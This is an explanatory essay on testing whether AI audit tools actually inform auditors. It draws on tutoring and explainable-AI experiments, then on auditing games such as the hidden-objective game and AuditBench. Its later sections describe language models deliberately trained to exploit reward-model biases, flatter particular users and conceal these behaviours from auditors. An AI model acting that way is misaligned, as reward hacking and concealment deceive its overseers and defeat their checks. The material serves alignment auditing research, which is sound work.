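The proposed cause is fluency. A good lecturer presents each step of an argument in order, without false starts, and students mistake the ease of following it for the ability to do it themselves. Deslauriers told The Hechinger Report, in *College students often don't know when they're learning*, that students who hear a superstar lecturer feel they are learning but won't remember the lecture an hour later. Students in an active class keep running into things they don't understand, and they may take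 the effort as a sign that the class is going badly. Deslauriers and McCarty, in *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*, advise teachers to tell students that this struggle is a sign of deep learning.

Fluency is a plausible explanation, but the active classes differed from the lectures in other ways too. In interviews, students complained that the active classes felt disjointed, and they worried that nobody would correct their errors, so some of the low ratings may reflect annoyance at the format.

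The timing of a test also affects which study method looks better. The Learning Scientists explain in *Unwanted Ease* that people remember a passage better on an immediate test if they reread it, but better on a delayed test if they practise recalling it. They add that some difficulty helps learning, but too much can hinder it.

An AI-written summary of a target model's behaviour resembles a polished lecture. Suppose one audit tool produces a clear paragraph about what is wrong with a model, while another shows the auditor ten transcripts and asks what they have in common. Auditors might well prefer the first tool even if they could predict the model better after using the second. A developer should assign auditors to the tools at random and score their predictions on new inputs, both immediately and a week later. The developer should adopt the second tool only if it leads to better predictions,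 since being harder to use does not make it better.

### A mathematics tutor that helped until the exam

AI tutors can also give students false confidence, because the students see themselves getting answers right. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey.

The students practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. A control group used only textbooks and class notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a chat program running on OpenAI's GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, a version with safeguards. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where some of the researchers work, teachers contributed to GPT Tutor, and its designers meant it to guide students with hints instead of giving them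 answers. All the students then took an exam without AI.

| Group | Practice score compared with control | Exam score compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These percentages are relative to the control group's scores. If the control group had averaged 30 out of 100 in both practice and the exam, GPT Base students would have averaged about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam. GPT Tutor students would have averaged 68 in practice and about 30 in the exam.

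Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice and then did worse on their own. GPT Tutor's safeguards prevented most of this harm. But despite their large gains during practice, GPT Tutor students did no better on the exam than students who had used textbooks.

The students were poor judges of these effects. Those who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the control group. Those who had used GPT Tutor tended to believe they had done better on the exam, although on average they had not. A research review by Microsoft (2025) likewise warns that students who use generative AI can overestimate their mastery.

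The GPT Tutor result is a particularly useful warning for developers of audit tools. A tool could teach auditors nothing lasting about a model even if its developer has removed its worst features, auditors' scores more than double while they use it, and they say they now understand the model better.

### Programmers learning a new library

Professionals learning on the job are more like auditors than high-school students are. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. The others had the same instructions and could search the web.

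Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors in code, working out what code did and explaining the library's main concepts. The AI group averaged 4.15 points lower out of 27, a statistically significant gap of about 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on the debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

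Shen and Tamkin suggest that the control group, which worked without AI, learned more because it made more mistakes. Its median programmer ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so the programmers had to learn the concept to fix them.

The researchers also watched recordings of how people used the assistant and identified six patterns.

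| Pattern | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
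| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

The 12 people in the last three patterns, who used AI to understand the library, averaged about 69% when each pattern is weighted by its number of people. That is close to the 67% average that Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports for the group without AI. The 12 who relied on AI to do the work averaged 33%.

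This does not prove that asking conceptual questions preserves learning. People chose how to use the assistant, and those already better at learning new libraries may have been more inclined to ask questions. Some of the groups are also tiny, and the 86% average comes from two people.

Some programmers pasted in the AI's code and others typed it out by hand. Those who typed it took longer but did not score noticeably better on the quiz. An audit tool designed to slow auditors down by making them copy out passages from transcripts might similarly take up their time without making them think.

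Unlike the Turkish students, these programmers had a fairly accurate sense of how much they had learned. The group without AI reported learning more and did learn more. Some people in the AI group wrote that they had been "lazy" or that their understanding still had gaps. However, the programmers answered these questions after the quiz, which may have shown them what they did not know. If so, a short test could help both auditors and the organisation judge how well the auditors understand.

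The experiment took about an hour, and the quiz came right after the tasks, so nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted. The researchers had also asked participants to work as fast as possible, which probably encouraged some to hand over the coding. At work, they would have had more reason to learn the library.

### Why results differed between AI tutoring trials

Several larger trials reported in 2026 found that AI help improved learning, though the gains varied widely in size. The experiments above therefore do not show that AI help generally prevents learning.

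Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of the AI model Gemini, in about half their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers introduced each topic, had students work with Gemini in pairs, then led a class discussion and summarised the main points. The Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more on a test written by an outside organisation, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Students who started with higher scores benefited most.

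The gain in Tennessee was much smaller. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools that randomly assigned grades within each school to use Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The students, who were already behind in mathematics, used the programs in daily remedial sessions. Over a school year, their scores rose about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more than those of students in the other grades. Earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor would have predicted a similar gain, so Khanmigo may have added little.

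Both tutors mostly withheld answers, so this cannot explain why the results differed. A more likely reason is how much students used them. In Sierra Leone, 69% of students in the Gemini classes spent at least 12 hours with it. In Tennessee, the median student sent Khanmigo no messages on two-thirds of practice days, and messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of students' messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but that "most students don't use it that way".

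The comparison groups also differed. The Sierra Leone trial compared Gemini with ordinary lessons in a country where qualified teachers are scarce, whereas many of the comparison students in Tennessee were using other mathematics software. The Sierra Leone trial also cannot separate the effect of Gemini from that of working in pairs and then discussing the topic as a class. Google similarly describes the teachers' work as essential to the result.

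*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also found that AI improved learning. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 science and mathematics classes. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes and adjusted them in response to students' comments. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. The tutoring was one-to-one, so the experiment shows what an AI tutor can do when people actually work with it.

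How students use AI may matter as much as whether they have it. Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that university students with access to AI later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on tests taken without it, and that the gain lasted at least a week. The gains were larger for students who used AI to explain concepts. Those who used it to generate text produced better work, but lost this advantage when the researchers took the AI away. This fits the patterns among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, although in both studies the participants chose how to use AI.

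Restricting access to an AI tutor does not always improve learning, either. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, ran an experiment with 334 university students preparing for an exam. Students who could use an AI tutor freely scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who first had to read the material on their own. This is a reason to be cautious about making auditors record a judgement before they see a tool's summary. Reading alone is not the same as committing to an answer, but both delay help to make people think more, and in this experiment the delay seems to have done more harm than good.

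The Tennessee result suggests that developers should also measure how much auditors use a tool. If auditors rarely open it, developers may learn little about the quality of the tool's evidence from a trial that finds no benefit. The trial would still be a fair test of what happens when an organisation simply makes the tool available.

### The case for testing auditors with their tools

Unlike students in an exam, auditors can keep using their tools, since an organisation that licenses an interpretability tool will presumably let its staff use it every day. On this view, the Turkish exam has no equivalent in auditing, and only the practice scores matter.

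*Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) distinguishes effects *with* a technology, which are changes in what people can do while using it, from effects *of* a technology, which are more general changes that remain afterwards. A calculator has a large effect of the first kind, because its user can divide long numbers in a second. It may have no effect of the second kind, or a negative one if the user forgets how to do long division.

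Students did better while using GPT Base but worse once it was taken away. Oreopoulos and Low describe a small experiment, in one class in the same Tennessee district, where the difference was less dramatic. Help from an AI tutor made students more likely to get the next question right, but the benefit on a short test a week later was small and uncertain.

*Do technologies make us smarter?* (Salomon and Perkins, 2013) later added effects *through* a technology, which occur when the technology changes the activity itself. Using AI to search 1,300 long transcripts, as METR did, may be an example. No small team could read them all unaided, so a test that required this would measure an ability nobody needs.

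The objection is therefore right that developers should measure uplift first if an audit tool's purpose is to find faults in models. A tool with a large uplift could be well worth having even if auditors learn nothing from it.

But an average score with the tool may not show whether the auditor contributes anything. Suppose a tool gives verdicts on 100 models, 90 of them correct. Priya accepts every verdict, so she also gets 90 right. Tom corrects six of the tool's ten mistakes but wrongly overrules two of its correct verdicts, so he gets 94. In an exam with 20 typical models, the tool would make about two mistakes. Priya would average 18 correct answers and Tom 18.8, a gap too small for one exam to detect reliably.

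The organisation could instead include ten cases in which it knows the tool is wrong and ten in which it is right. Priya would then get ten right, and Tom would average nearly 16. Auditors should not know how many wrong verdicts to expect, or they might distrust the tool more than usual. The organisation should also report scores on the two sets separately, because the tool makes far more mistakes in this exam than it would in real work.

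Including known mistakes in the tool's output tests whether auditors catch its mistakes more directly than taking the tool away does, because an auditor could do well alone and still defer to a confidently worded summary. But the organisers can include only mistakes they know about, and the tool may fail on a new target model in a way they have never seen. Testing auditors without the tool gives some indication of whether they know enough to notice an unfamiliar mistake.

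### When an audit needs an unaided test

Bastani and colleagues say that learning still matters because AI makes mistakes and its users must check its work. The risk is that the people who rely on a tool most will lose, or never develop, the skills they need to check it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the largest gap was in debugging, which programmers need to catch an AI's errors. Because the participants were learning something new, the experiment does not show that an experienced auditor would lose skills by using a tool.

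How much the auditor's own knowledge matters depends on what the tool produces. If a tool finds a prompt that makes a model write malware, the auditor can run the prompt and check the reply. This requires recognising malware but not knowing how the tool found the prompt, so it is enough to test the auditor with the tool. If the tool reports that a model "is planning to deceive the user", there may be no quick way to check. The auditor has to decide what the claim would predict, whether the evidence supports it and what else could explain it. An organisation should test whether the auditor can do this without the tool before relying on them to judge such reports.

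Testing auditors without the tool is also important when they have the authority to clear a model. When the tool finds nothing, the auditor has no prompt to run or claim to test, and must judge whether the search covered the right places. That will be difficult for someone who knows only what the tool usually reports.

The test should call for judgements like those the auditor will have to make. For example, auditors could study a model with the tool and then, without the tool, predict the model's replies to new prompts. They could also read raw transcripts and say which conclusions the transcripts support. They should not have to do by hand what only software can do, such as decoding millions of activations.

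Organisers will need to make sure people work alone. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers then switched to a platform where they could record participants' screens.

Testing an AI agent after taking the tool away would reveal very little if the agent keeps no memory of earlier audits, because it cannot retain anything it learned from the tool. Developers should still run the agent without the tool to measure how much the tool helps. They should also include cases where the tool is wrong, because an agent can defer to a bad summary as easily as a person can.

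## Experiments on whether explanations help people predict a model

The classroom trials tested what people knew about physics, mathematics or code after a lesson. Researchers in explainable AI have run similar experiments on what people learn about an AI model. They show people explanations of the model's decisions, then test whether they can predict what it will do next. The researchers use these predictions to judge whether an explanation is useful, whereas BUGGY used predictions to check a trainee's diagnosis of a pupil.

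### How to run a prediction test

Participants first look at examples of a model's inputs and outputs, then predict its outputs on new inputs. Next they study explanations of the examples and predict again. A control group goes through the same steps without explanations, because people may improve just from seeing the examples twice. If accuracy rises from 60% to 72% with explanations and from 60% to 68% in the control group, the explanations account for four of the 12 percentage points gained.

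The test comes in two forms. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for an altered version of that input.

A badly designed test can make a useless explanation look good. Many explanations reveal the model's output, so people who are shown one for the test input may only have to read off the answer. People can also score well by solving the problem themselves. If a model is right 83% of the time about whether someone has a high income, a participant who knew everyone's real income could predict its output 83% of the time without knowing how it works. Researchers can prevent this by choosing test inputs so that the model is wrong on half of them.

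### Five explanation methods in 2020

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, took both precautions in an experiment with 32 undergraduates and two small neural networks. One network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

The study compared five kinds of explanation. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one input, then lists the words or facts that count most, with a weight for each. Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model will very probably make the same prediction. Prototype shows a similar case that the model has learned to treat as typical. Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that would reverse the prediction. Composite combines the other four.

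In the forward test, students studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then saw the same examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. The counterfactual test also had a round without explanations followed by a round with them. Before seeing explanations, students were right about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes, compared with 50% for random guessing.

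The table combines both tests. Changes are in percentage points. Ratings are students' average answers, on a scale from 1 to 7, when asked whether an explanation showed why the system "thought what it did".

| Method | Change, reviews | Rating, reviews | Change, incomes | Rating, incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | 4.78 | +11.3 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | 3.86 | +5.0 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | 4.45 | +1.7 | 4.20 |
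| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | 3.85 | +5.3 | 4.61 |
| Composite | +3.8 | 4.47 | +0.3 | 5.10 |

Only LIME's gain on incomes was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal divided the results by type of test instead, Prototype had a significant gain of 9.5 points on counterfactual questions but a loss of 2.6 points on forward ones. Across these 20 comparisons, about one would be significant by chance even if no explanation worked, so both successes are tentative. The failures are uncertain too, because the other estimates are about as imprecise as LIME's gain on incomes, which has a confidence interval of about 2 to 20 points.

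The experiment also had no separate control group. Each student's first round served as the baseline, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

One test question shows how an accurate explanation can fail to help. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the model switched to negative. Anchor's explanation of the original was the single word "bittersweet". This explanation describes what the model does when the word is present, but students had to predict what it does when the word is absent. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this question were right. An audit tool that names a feature behind a model's behaviour should also show what the model does without that feature.

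Students' ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped. Composite had the second-highest rating on incomes but added almost nothing. When Hase and Bansal checked individual answers to the counterfactual questions on reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. Ratings may therefore carry either no information or a modest amount about an explanation's usefulness.

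This comparison of methods is now mainly of historical interest because auditors today examine language models far larger than these two networks. The test is still useful, and researchers now also run versions of it with AI agents as the predictors.

### When predicting a model differs from working with it

Someone who can predict a model may still use its advice badly. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared these two abilities using photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and was right 75% of the time. As an explanation, it showed either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

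In the first experiment, 183 people saw each meal's true fat content and an explanation, then predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, and 62% preferred the explanations that showed similar plates.

In the second experiment, people judged the meals themselves. Those who worked without the AI were right 46% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw its recommendations and 74% for those who saw explanations as well. This time 63% preferred the ingredient lists. But when the AI was wrong, people judged only 48% of meals correctly with the ingredient lists, compared with 63% with the similar plates.

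People therefore gave higher ratings to the explanation that left them more exposed to the AI's mistakes, and the prediction test showed no difference between the two. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suspect that people must study an explanation to predict an AI, but can ignore it when they have a recommendation to accept.

This is a serious objection to relying on prediction tests alone. It applies less to auditors, because predicting what a model will do is a large part of their job. But auditors also have to decide whether to believe a tool, often under time pressure. An exam that includes known mistakes in the tool's output would test that decision, and it would probably have revealed the weakness of the ingredient lists.

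The same article offers some support for having auditors record a judgement before they see a tool's summary. It cites an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made the best decisions when they had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. Fischer and colleagues' result suggests the opposite, but their students only had to read first, not decide.

### Confidence that lasted until people saw their scores

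The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief, which people often hold, that they understand something, such as how a bicycle works, until they have to explain it. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for this illusion in people who used explanations of an AI that predicted loan defaults.

Participants explored a table of loan requests. Red cells marked facts that raised the predicted risk, and blue cells marked facts that lowered it. They then described in writing how the AI worked, answered eight prediction questions and saw their scores. At each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. One group of 107 worked alone online, and another of 40 worked while a researcher watched by video.

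| Time of rating | Online group | Supervised group |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing an account | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After answering the prediction questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their scores | 3.64 | 3.73 |

Both groups did only slightly better than chance. The online group averaged 2.66 correct answers out of eight and the supervised group 2.85, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Answering the questions did not lower people's confidence. In the online group, confidence fell only when people saw their scores, dropping below its level before they saw any explanation. The supervised group had already lowered their ratings significantly after writing their accounts. They had spent an average of nearly 11 minutes writing, compared with about seven for the online group.

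Some of the final drop may be due to disappointment rather than a better judgement of what participants knew. The experiment cannot show whether the explanations improved predictions, because nobody took the test without having seen them. It does suggest that a short test will not correct auditors' overconfidence unless they learn their results. Asking auditors to write down what they think a model is doing may also help, if they take the time to do it properly.

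### A tutor that explained its own hints

Tutoring researchers have also tested explanations of a tutor's own decisions. In *Toward Personalized XAI*, Conati, Barral and colleagues (2021) studied a program that teaches an algorithm for solving constraint satisfaction problems, in which a student must find values that obey a set of rules. The program compares a student's actions with those of earlier students who learned a lot or a little. For example, if a student keeps resetting the problem, as those who learned a little often did, the program may recommend resetting it less often.

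The researchers added explanations of why the program had predicted low learning and how it had chosen the hint. Students with access to the explanations trusted the hints more, found them more useful and were more willing to use them again than students who had only the hints.

*Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, a follow-up study by Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), reports that in the earlier experiment, students low in conscientiousness learned more with the explanations, while highly conscientious students learned more without them. Students with a low "need for cognition", psychologists' term for a taste for demanding thought, paid less attention to the explanations.

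The follow-up recruited only students who were low in both traits. For one group, the first page of the explanation opened automatically with each hint, and a message encouraged students to keep reading if they tried to close it within 27 seconds. The other group had to click a button to see an explanation, and only 7 of 16 ever did. The first group looked at explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, compared with 7 seconds for the second group. The first group also learned more and reported understanding the hints better.

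However, two students who had to click for explanations read the later pages for far longer than the others but learned very little. They may have been confused, or the explanations may have distracted them from the algorithm.

Developers of audit tools should therefore check how a tool's effect differs between users, as well as its average effect. If a tool helps half of its users make three more correct predictions and causes the other half to make three fewer, its average uplift is zero, and a trial that reported only the average would hide both the benefit and the harm. The follow-up also gives no reason to require explanations for everyone, since it did not include the conscientious students who had learned less with them.

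### Two experiments from 2026

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from an AI. One group saw only the AI's prediction. A second also saw how much each feature of the house had contributed to the prediction. The other two groups saw counterfactual explanations, which describe changes that would have led to a lower prediction, using either a single value for each feature or a range. For example, the prediction might fall by €50,000 if the house had 95 square metres of living space (a single value) or between 90 and 100 (a range).

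People who saw ranges estimated the true prices significantly more accurately than the control group. Those who saw single values or feature contributions also did somewhat better, but not significantly. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that ranges are better than single values.

Röber and colleagues treat this result as evidence that participants understood the AI better, but participants may instead have done better in the first stage because they moved their estimates closer to the AI's. They generally made smaller errors when they followed the AI than when they relied on themselves. In a later stage, people who had seen ranges chose to let the AI estimate the price more often than the control group did, at least when they had full information about the house.

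The experiment also tested understanding more directly by asking participants to estimate the AI's prediction without seeing it. The groups did not differ significantly on this test. This result matters more for auditors, because they have to understand how the target model behaves.

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts that explained the decisions of AI models, including a heat map of a circuit board and a graph of bicycle rentals. Each participant saw every chart once alone and once with a written explanation of it by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised average agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale. Trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both increases were statistically significant and were largest for people who had seldom used such charts.

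The study measured only participants' sense of understanding. They did not have to predict anything, find an error or decide whether to follow the model. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have helped people understand the charts or only made them think they did, and they recommend testing comprehension and error detection in high-stakes uses.

The text also gave people reasons to trust the system that had nothing to do with understanding the chart. The researchers had instructed the language model to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy. For the circuit board, the model wrote that similar heat maps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That chart had one of the two largest increases in both understanding and trust. The detection figures could reasonably make a reader trust the system more without helping them understand what the colours meant.

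### What ratings are good for

Ratings are easy to collect, and they can reveal problems that a test score cannot. When Bahel and colleagues first displayed explanations automatically, people in a pilot study complained that the explanation window distracted them from the hint. The researchers made the hint more prominent, and people in a second pilot read it first. A prediction test might have shown that something was wrong, but not that the window was too conspicuous.

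Ratings may also help predict whether people will use a tool. Even an excellent tool is useless if auditors avoid it, as many students in Tennessee avoided their AI tutor. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that trust and preference may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI's explanations. Conati and colleagues found that explanations raised students' intention to use the hints again, but people may not follow through on such intentions. A developer can check the tool's logs to see whether the auditors who liked it used it again.

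A reasonable rule is to use satisfaction ratings to improve an audit tool's interface, but never as evidence that the tool informs auditors. Suppose auditors rate one version 5.8 out of 7 and predict the target model correctly 12 times out of 20, while they rate another version 5.1 and predict correctly 15 times. If the difference holds up across enough auditors and target models, the developer should choose the second version and use auditors' complaints to make it easier to use. The developer should then repeat the prediction test after each substantial change, because making the screen clearer may have removed something the auditors needed.

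The rule for auditors is inferred from studies of students and online volunteers. A developer could test it in an auditing game by giving some auditors a well-written explanation of a different model. If they rate it as highly as the other auditors rate the correct explanation, the ratings measure the quality of the writing.

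## Auditing games with planted behaviours: good evidence that auditors fail to use

Auditing games test a harder task than prediction tests do. Participants in a prediction test know what they have to predict, but an auditor searching for a hidden fault doesn't know what kind of fault to look for, or whether there is one. In the largest of these games, tools often produced good evidence that the auditor then overlooked or misread.

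### Four teams and one hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a game in which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a hidden objective in a version of the company's AI model Claude and challenged four teams of researchers to find it.

The objective was to earn high scores from reward models, the programs that rate an AI model's replies during training to steer it towards replies people like. Reward models have biases, which an AI model can exploit instead of being helpful. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such biases. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, one favoured recipes that include chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish, and another favoured a style of variable name that Python programmers normally avoid.

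Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same behaviour in another model. They trained it first on invented documents that described the biases, then to write replies that exploited most of those biases. The model also exploited biases they had left out of the second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general aim as well as specific habits. Marks and colleagues had also trained the original model to conceal its objective.

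Three of the four teams had the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it.

Marks told VentureBeat that human teams spend a few days on audits like this, but one auditor was much faster. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that the winning team had a sparse autoencoder. Its one member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. Those colleagues therefore formed a separate team, which did less well.

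This result is impressive for one auditor, but it does not show that the autoencoder was responsible. The successful teams also had training data, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, says that success relied heavily on that data. An outside auditor may not have it. Four teams and one target model are also too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it.

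Another successful technique was to have the model write the user's next message. Marks explained that the model had learned to keep its objective secret when replying as the assistant, but sometimes revealed it when writing as the user. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in the original game, only 1.2% of these samples revealed information about the biases. At that rate, an auditor has an 11% chance of seeing at least one revealing message in ten samples and a 70% chance in 100.

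### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. Anyone with access to the model can record these numbers, but a single number is hard to interpret because it usually helps represent many unrelated ideas.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler neural network that researchers train on a large collection of these lists. It learns to rebuild each list by adding together patterns, called features, chosen from many thousands. It is "sparse" because only a few features are active at once, and an "autoencoder" because its output should match its input. Limiting the number of active features makes each one more likely to correspond to something recognisable. In an invented example, the network might reduce thousands of activations to three features, with strengths of 4.1 for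 recipes, 2.7 for chocolate and 0.9 for polite requests.

Researchers, or an AI model working for them, read the passages on which a feature is most active and write a label for it. An auditor can then run the target model on a prompt and read the labels of the active features.

In the replication by Sheshadri and colleagues, one feature was active when the model put a country's population in brackets, added needless decimal places, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. All of these behaviours exploited biases on the list, and the feature was also active on the training documents that described them. The feature looks like an excellent clue, but an auditor might have ignored it if its label was based on the original model, where it was active mainly on technical writing such as chemistry before this training. The researchers already knew what the model was hiding, and they are unsure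 whether the feature would have helped a team that did not know.

### AuditBench: an AI agent as the auditor

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent that keeps no memory can replay it as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that played the Marks game with tools for chatting, searching the training data and examining activations. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often became fixated on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. These figures may overstate the agent's ability, because the developers had also used this game to improve it.

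AuditBench, the collection of target models that Sheshadri and colleagues released in 2026, extends this method from one target to 56. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally, and another favours Russia's interests when discussing foreign policy.

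The researchers planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with invented documents describing it. They also trained every model to conceal its behaviour, using one of two methods that differed in effectiveness. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two planting methods and the two concealment methods gave 56 models.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool or set of tools. The agent investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another AI model judged whether any of them was right. Each combination of target and configuration was run 16 times, for a total of 11,648 audits.

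### What the tools added

The table gives the average success rate across all target models for nine of the 13 configurations. "With helper" means a second AI model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs, ran the target on them and gave the agent the results.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with helper | 53.2% |
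| Continuing a reply from given opening words, with helper | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

In earlier results, published in March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues put chat alone at about 37%. They later found an error in the training data of some target models, retrained those models and repeated every experiment.

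The three best tools all work from the target's outputs. One was particularly useful for the model that favours Anthropic researchers. When that model wrote messages as the user, it often introduced itself as someone from Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, but it rarely found it with chat alone.

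Tools that read or alter activations gave mixed results. One was an activation oracle, which answers questions about the target's activations. AuditBench ran the target on 50 fixed prompts and asked the oracle the same question five times about each token. The agent then read a filtered set of the answers. The other tools were sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering (which add a chosen pattern to the target's activations to change its replies), and the logit lens (which shows what word the target would produce if it stopped at an earlier layer).

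These five tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker concealment training. Some gains were large. Chat alone exposed a model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs, while the sparse autoencoder exposed it in 8 and the oracle in 14. But two of the output-based tools exposed it in 15. On models with the stronger concealment training, the five tools lowered average success by about 3.5 percentage points.

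The hardest targets had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger concealment training. On these targets, nine of the 12 extra tools or sets of tools lowered the agent's success rate compared with chat alone, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points. A developer who tested a tool only on the easiest targets would greatly overestimate how much it helps.

These results apply to particular versions of the tools. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a better way of steering towards honesty led the agent to the right answer in about 83% to 91% of audits of document-trained models, compared with 42% to 44% without steering and 35% to 39% with AuditBench's version. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports 59% on AuditBench for a method that trains models to describe their own learned behaviour, compared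 with 53% for the next-best method. Access to a model's internals can therefore be useful. Activation oracles have made less progress, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that they have not yet given AI agents clear gains.

### Why good evidence went to waste

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. In one test, an AI model read a batch of the tool's output and guessed the behaviour. In another, an AI judge that knew the behaviour checked whether individual outputs contained strong evidence of it. Some tools did well on these tests but did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

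First, agents used good tools too little. In two-thirds of the runs where agents could have the target continue raw text, they never did. The version with a helper reliably exposed certain behaviours in document-trained models, but without the helper agents found them in only about 15% of runs. When agents could write the opening words of the target's reply, they often chose words the target would probably have used anyway. According to the March post, agents also often tried a tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary conversation, which is far too few if one output in a hundred is revealing.

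This resembles the behaviour of the geometry students who rarely opened the glossary. A helper solves the problem by doing the repetitive work for the agent, but it also supplies many more samples. AuditBench limited how much the agent could write but did not limit how much output its tools could return. The jump from 35% to 58% may therefore come partly from having more evidence and partly from using it better.

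More activity does not always improve results either. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), an agent that ran its own experiments to explain parts of a model averaged 14.2 tool calls per part, but did about as well as a simpler system that did not run its own experiments.

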